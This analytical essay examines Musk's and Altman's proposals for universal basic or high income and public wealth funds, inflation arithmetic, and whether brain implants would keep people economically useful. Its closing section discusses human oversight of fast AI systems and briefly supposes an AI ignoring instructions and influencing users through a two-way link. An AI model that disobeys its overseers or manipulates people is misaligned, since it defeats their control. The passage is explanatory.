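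Altman said in April 2026 that he no longer believed in UBI as much as he once did, and that he now favoured "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities" (Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*). His company, OpenAI, had published a similar proposal that month for a public wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The appeal is that citizens' income would rise with the profits of AI, without a new fight over taxes each year. Compute, meaning time on AI companies' machines, is worse to hand out because people can't use it to pay rent unless someone will buy it. OpenAI would also gain if the public held its product as a kind of currency.

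A fund that pays equal cash dividends to everyone is a way of financing a UBI, but it would have to be very large. At a return of 4 percent a year, paying $3.24 trillion in dividends would require $81 trillion of assets, about two and a half times US GDP. Alaska's oil fund, the best-known example, paid each eligible resident $1,606 in 2019. The government would also have to buy the shares before AI made them expensive, so a fund is of little use as an emergency measure.

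A UBI's main advantage over all of these alternatives is that nobody has to establish why a person is out of work or how long they will be. That would matter a great deal if job losses were fast, widespread and permanent. Advocates also argue that a UBI would support demand. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) cites the futurist Martin Ford's point that if jobs stop giving consumers money to spend, something else has to. This is a good argument for large transfers of some kind, but paying only people without work would support demand too.

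### From basic income to high income

Musk has since promised more than a basic income. In London on 2 November 2023, he told Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, that "we won't have universal basic income, we'll have universal high income", as quoted by Taylor (2023) in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*. He said that eventually "no job is needed", though people could still work for personal satisfaction. The high income seemed to consist largely of access to the technology, which Musk called an equaliser. He was more specific on 17 April 2026, when he wrote on X that high-income checks from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI.

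On 29 September 2026, outside the White House, Musk again predicted an age of abundance with a universal high income. When he promised everyone better medical care, a reporter called out that people without a job wouldn't get it. Musk replied, "Jobs have always changed", and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). But economies absorbed those clerks into other work without a UBI. If AI affects work as the digital computer did, his example is a reason to expect new jobs, and federal income checks would be unnecessary.

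A high income would also cost much more than a basic one. At $5,000 a month, the gross cost would be about $16 trillion a year, half of today's GDP. For that cost to be no more than a tenth of GDP, output would have to grow fivefold, which would take 54 years at 3 percent annual growth or 17 years at 10 percent.

### Would the checks cause inflation?

Musk's April post also said there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services far in excess of the increase in the money supply. Economists relate these quantities with an identity:

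money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar buys something. If it stays steady while money grows by 10 percent and output by 3 percent, prices rise by about 7 percent (1.10 / 1.03 = 1.068). If output instead grows faster than money, prices fall. Musk's conclusion therefore follows from his assumption, but whether output will grow that fast is an open question.

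Output would have to grow very fast to keep prices stable if the government created the money. The US money supply is about $23 trillion, so $3.24 trillion of new money would increase it by 14 percent in the first year. If output grew by 3 percent and money circulated at the same rate as before, prices would rise by about 11 percent. Checks of $5,000 a month would increase the money supply by 70 percent and prices by about 65 percent. *Universal Basic Income* reports a similar problem in Iran, where monthly cash payments to each person did not increase purchasing power, because the government did not use its extra oil revenue to import more goods.

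Widerquist calls Musk's claim possible but naive and wishful. He argues that a government can't count on it year after year, and will probably need taxes to hold back spending by wealthier people. This seems right. Paying for the checks with taxes creates no new money, although money might circulate somewhat faster if the recipients spend it sooner than the taxpayers would have. The best defence of Musk is that a wave of job losses would reduce spending, so a government could create some money without pushing prices up. That could justify deficits during a slump, but not permanent high incomes without taxes.

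Widerquist also objects to the focus on unemployment. He points out that US unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s despite half a century of automation, while pay has stagnated and jobs have become less secure. He therefore considers a UBI already overdue. His argument is based on fairness and doesn't depend on automation causing job losses.

The libertarian magazine Reason opposes a universal income in *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. It argues that 300 years of labour-saving machines have not reduced the total number of jobs, that people will keep a comparative advantage in some work, and that a universal income would lead many to stay home just when they should be looking for new jobs. Bandoch and Corinth (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, also worry that people would work less, and prefer training, apprenticeships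 and work incentives.

Recipients in the trial cut their work by around 5 percent, and most of those with jobs kept them, so the payments did reduce work, but by less than Reason suggested. People also keep a UBI when they take a job, so it doesn't pay them not to work. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage, and if machines pushed most wages below that level, the economy would lose little when people worked less. Reason's objection is strongest before then, while there are still decent jobs to move into and a large enough check could persuade people not to look for them.

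## Whether people need to merge with machines to stay useful

Musk's case for merging starts from the claim that people are already partly digital. In Dubai he said the mind has three layers: the "animal brain or the primal brain", the cortex, which does the thinking, and a "digital tertiary layer", as SiliconANGLE (2017) quoted him. He saw the connection between the cortex and the digital layer as the weak point, "particularly output", according to Fortune (2017). People take in information with their eyes far faster than they can send it with their fingers. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines* reports his figures of "a trillion bits per second" for computers and about 10 for people typing on a phone.

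A high-bandwidth link to the brain would remove this bottleneck and create what Musk called a symbiosis between human and machine intelligence. He hoped this would let people keep up with AI and steer it.

### Two meanings of merging

If the digital tools people already use count as a digital layer, then merging with machines can simply mean relying on those tools, and a "closer merger" only requires people to rely on them more. The forecast can hardly fail on this weak reading, because reliance on digital tools had been growing for decades by 2017, and chatbots have continued the trend.

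In the strong sense, merging means a direct link between brain and computer. Vance uses the word this way in *The Merge*, contrasting people who use AI through chat windows with Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive an implant from Musk's company Neuralink. In a 2018 interview with Axios, Musk said that an implant for symbiosis with AI was "probably on the order of a decade" away, or about 2028. Only the strong sense depends on the bandwidth argument, because using a phone doesn't require surgery.

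### Whether the fingers are the bottleneck

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate the output of an expert typist, who manages 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit on average. A keystroke would carry 5 bits if a keyboard had 32 equally likely keys, but typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Musk's figure is right for an expert typist and too high for everyone else. The New York Times (2024) reported that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute. At 1 bit per character, that is about 4 bits per second.

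A computer's trillion bits per second is a poor comparison with a typist's 10, because the first figure measures raw data and the second includes only what remains after everything predictable is removed. By the typist's measure, a chatbot that writes 75 words a second produces 375 bits per second, which is about 40 times as fast as a person, not 100 billion times.

The more serious problem for Musk's argument is that people may not think much faster than they type. To measure this, Zheng and Meister count how many different results a person could have produced in a task, ignoring irrelevant variations such as how hard they press a key. They then divide the base-2 logarithm of that number by the time taken to get the information rate.

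Their best example is a competition in which people study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing about 65 bits. A record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and then solved the cube in a little over 7 seconds. If slow hands were the main limit, studying the cube should have taken a much smaller share of the time.

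| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the feeling that our inner life is much richer than anything we can express. A person could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though they could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead.

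The table shows that 10 bits per second is a slightly oversimplified figure. The estimate for speech comes from a different method. Counting one bit per character, as for typists, gives only 13 bits per second for someone narrating a presentation at 160 words a minute. But even if the true ceiling is 40 bits per second, a perfect implant would only match the speed of ordinary talking.

### What the critics reply

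Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones Musk wanted to speed up.

Matt Angle, who runs Neuralink's competitor Paradromics, has a commercial reason to want high-bandwidth implants but largely accepts the low figure too. He writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a modem from 1959 could carry everything a person wants to do. But he argues that an implant has to record far more than it sends, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. He also points out that people value experience as well as results,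 so a blind person may want to see their children's faces and not just hear a description of them. Both are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but neither suggests that healthy people form thoughts faster than they can express them.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't exclude a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Even the Rubik's cube test counts only what the person can later use. Musk's argument requires such a stream, but whether one exists is an open question.

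Jiang also explains why an implant couldn't transmit everything it detected. The brain activates words that a person reads silently or considers and rejects, so the user has to confirm which ones they mean. If they confirm by reading the text before it goes out, reading speed limits the output to about three to four and a half times that of an expert typist. A chatbot that drafts an email for someone to approve already offers much the same gain without surgery.

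### What implants can do in late 2026

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, with thin electrode threads running into the part of the brain that controls movement. Software translates the activity there into computer commands. The company had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that by November the company had more than 30 and the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental.

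Neuralink participants can control computers, phones and robotic arms. Antipov (2026) reports in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* that one reached 11.32 bits per second with a cursor, which Neuralink calls a record and says is better than most able-bodied people manage. Tesla North puts ordinary mouse use at 8 to 10 bits per second. Antipov warns that comparisons are rough because laboratories use different tasks and formulas.

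Cursor tests also measure how quickly and accurately a participant can point at a target chosen by a computer, which is different from measuring thought. If the computer picks one of 900 squares at random and the participant has to select it, each correct selection counts as nearly 10 bits, so 11.32 bits per second is little more than one selection a second.

Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that the best of three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude". So far the gain since 2017 is roughly threefold, which brings users to about the speed of a computer mouse. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second, but that is the capacity of the company's device, not a person's rate of output.

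Implants that produce text are easier to compare with ordinary communication. In October 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had reached 75 words a minute within a week of first using its speech system. About 6 percent of the words were wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The rival BrainGate group has people attempt the finger movements of typing. Its faster participant reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The last column of the table below applies the typist's rule and ignores errors.

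| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | about 2 |
| Average typist | 51 | about 4 |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | about 6 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrating a presentation | 160 | about 13 |

Even the slowest of these can change the life of someone who can't speak or move. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that another implant, developed at the University of California, Davis, has given a man with ALS 99 percent accurate speech over two years of daily use, and that he works full time. Arbaugh, who used to operate a screen with a stick in his mouth, says on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page that he found work through his implant. Output really was the bottleneck for both men, and removing it helped them work.

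That is a long way from making a healthy worker more productive. All the trials on Neuralink's page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision impairment. A healthy person who got the speech implant today would need brain surgery and would communicate through the implant at half the speed of talking. Jiang expects large gains at first, because implants bypass damaged nerves and muscles, and smaller gains later, when the limit is how quickly a person can form and confirm what they mean.

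### Whether a faster link would keep people useful

People already benefit from AI at work without an implant. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. These savings are self-reported and don't guarantee that anyone keeps their job, but they show that a keyboard is fast enough to get a lot out of AI.

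A few typed sentences can start hours of machine work. Suppose a person spends 5 minutes writing instructions, an AI works for two hours, and the person then spends 55 minutes checking the result. A brain-computer link that made the writing ten times faster would save four and a half minutes out of three hours, or 2.5 percent. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. Faster output from the brain would do little to speed up those later stages.

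A faster brain link also can't make a person's contribution valuable if the machine does better alone. A weak chess player won't improve a much stronger program's play by suggesting moves more quickly. People may keep a comparative advantage in some work, but that depends on machine time being scarce, and a brain link doesn't change how scarce it is. Musk expected robots to do most jobs better than people even with the link.

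Musk could answer that these objections treat the link as a faster keyboard, when he had in mind something closer to an extra part of the brain. The cortex and the older parts of the brain work together continuously, mostly without our noticing. An AI connected in a similar way might detect that someone was confused or had spotted a mistake before they could put it into words. This is plausible, since Jiang expects better implants to read error signals, attention and fatigue more precisely. An AI could learn a great deal from such signals even if deliberate choices were limited to 10 bits per second.

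A brain-machine link might also send information into the brain and make people more capable. Jiang doubts that a device could implant a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's hands, muscles and practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or concepts into the brain. If it could, people might have more to contribute, and the claim that merging would keep them useful would be much stronger. But no implant does this today, and Musk's argument in Dubai was mainly about output from the brain. An AI that only reads people's doubts and wishes would probably serve them better, but that gives an employer little reason to pay them.

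### Whether it would keep people in control

A fast link might help people steer an AI by letting them correct it sooner and describe what they want in more detail, but it wouldn't let them supervise every step of a fast system. Approving or rejecting an action takes about one bit, so at 10 bits per second a person could judge at most 10 actions a second, and far fewer if they had to understand each one. If the AI took 1,000 actions a second, making the link four times faster would raise the share a person could check from 1 percent to 4 percent at best. People would still have to give general instructions and rely on the AI to follow them.

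Whether an AI follows instructions depends on how its developers trained it and whether people can restrict its access or shut it down, not on the bandwidth of their connection to it. If an AI ignores someone's instructions, a perfect connection gives them no more authority over it than typing does. A two-way link could leave them with less, because the AI would have a direct way to influence their brain.

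Musk told Axios that he also wanted to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. Giving more people access to AI might help prevent this, and phones can provide that access far more cheaply than surgery. People with implants would also depend on the company that maintains the implants' software.
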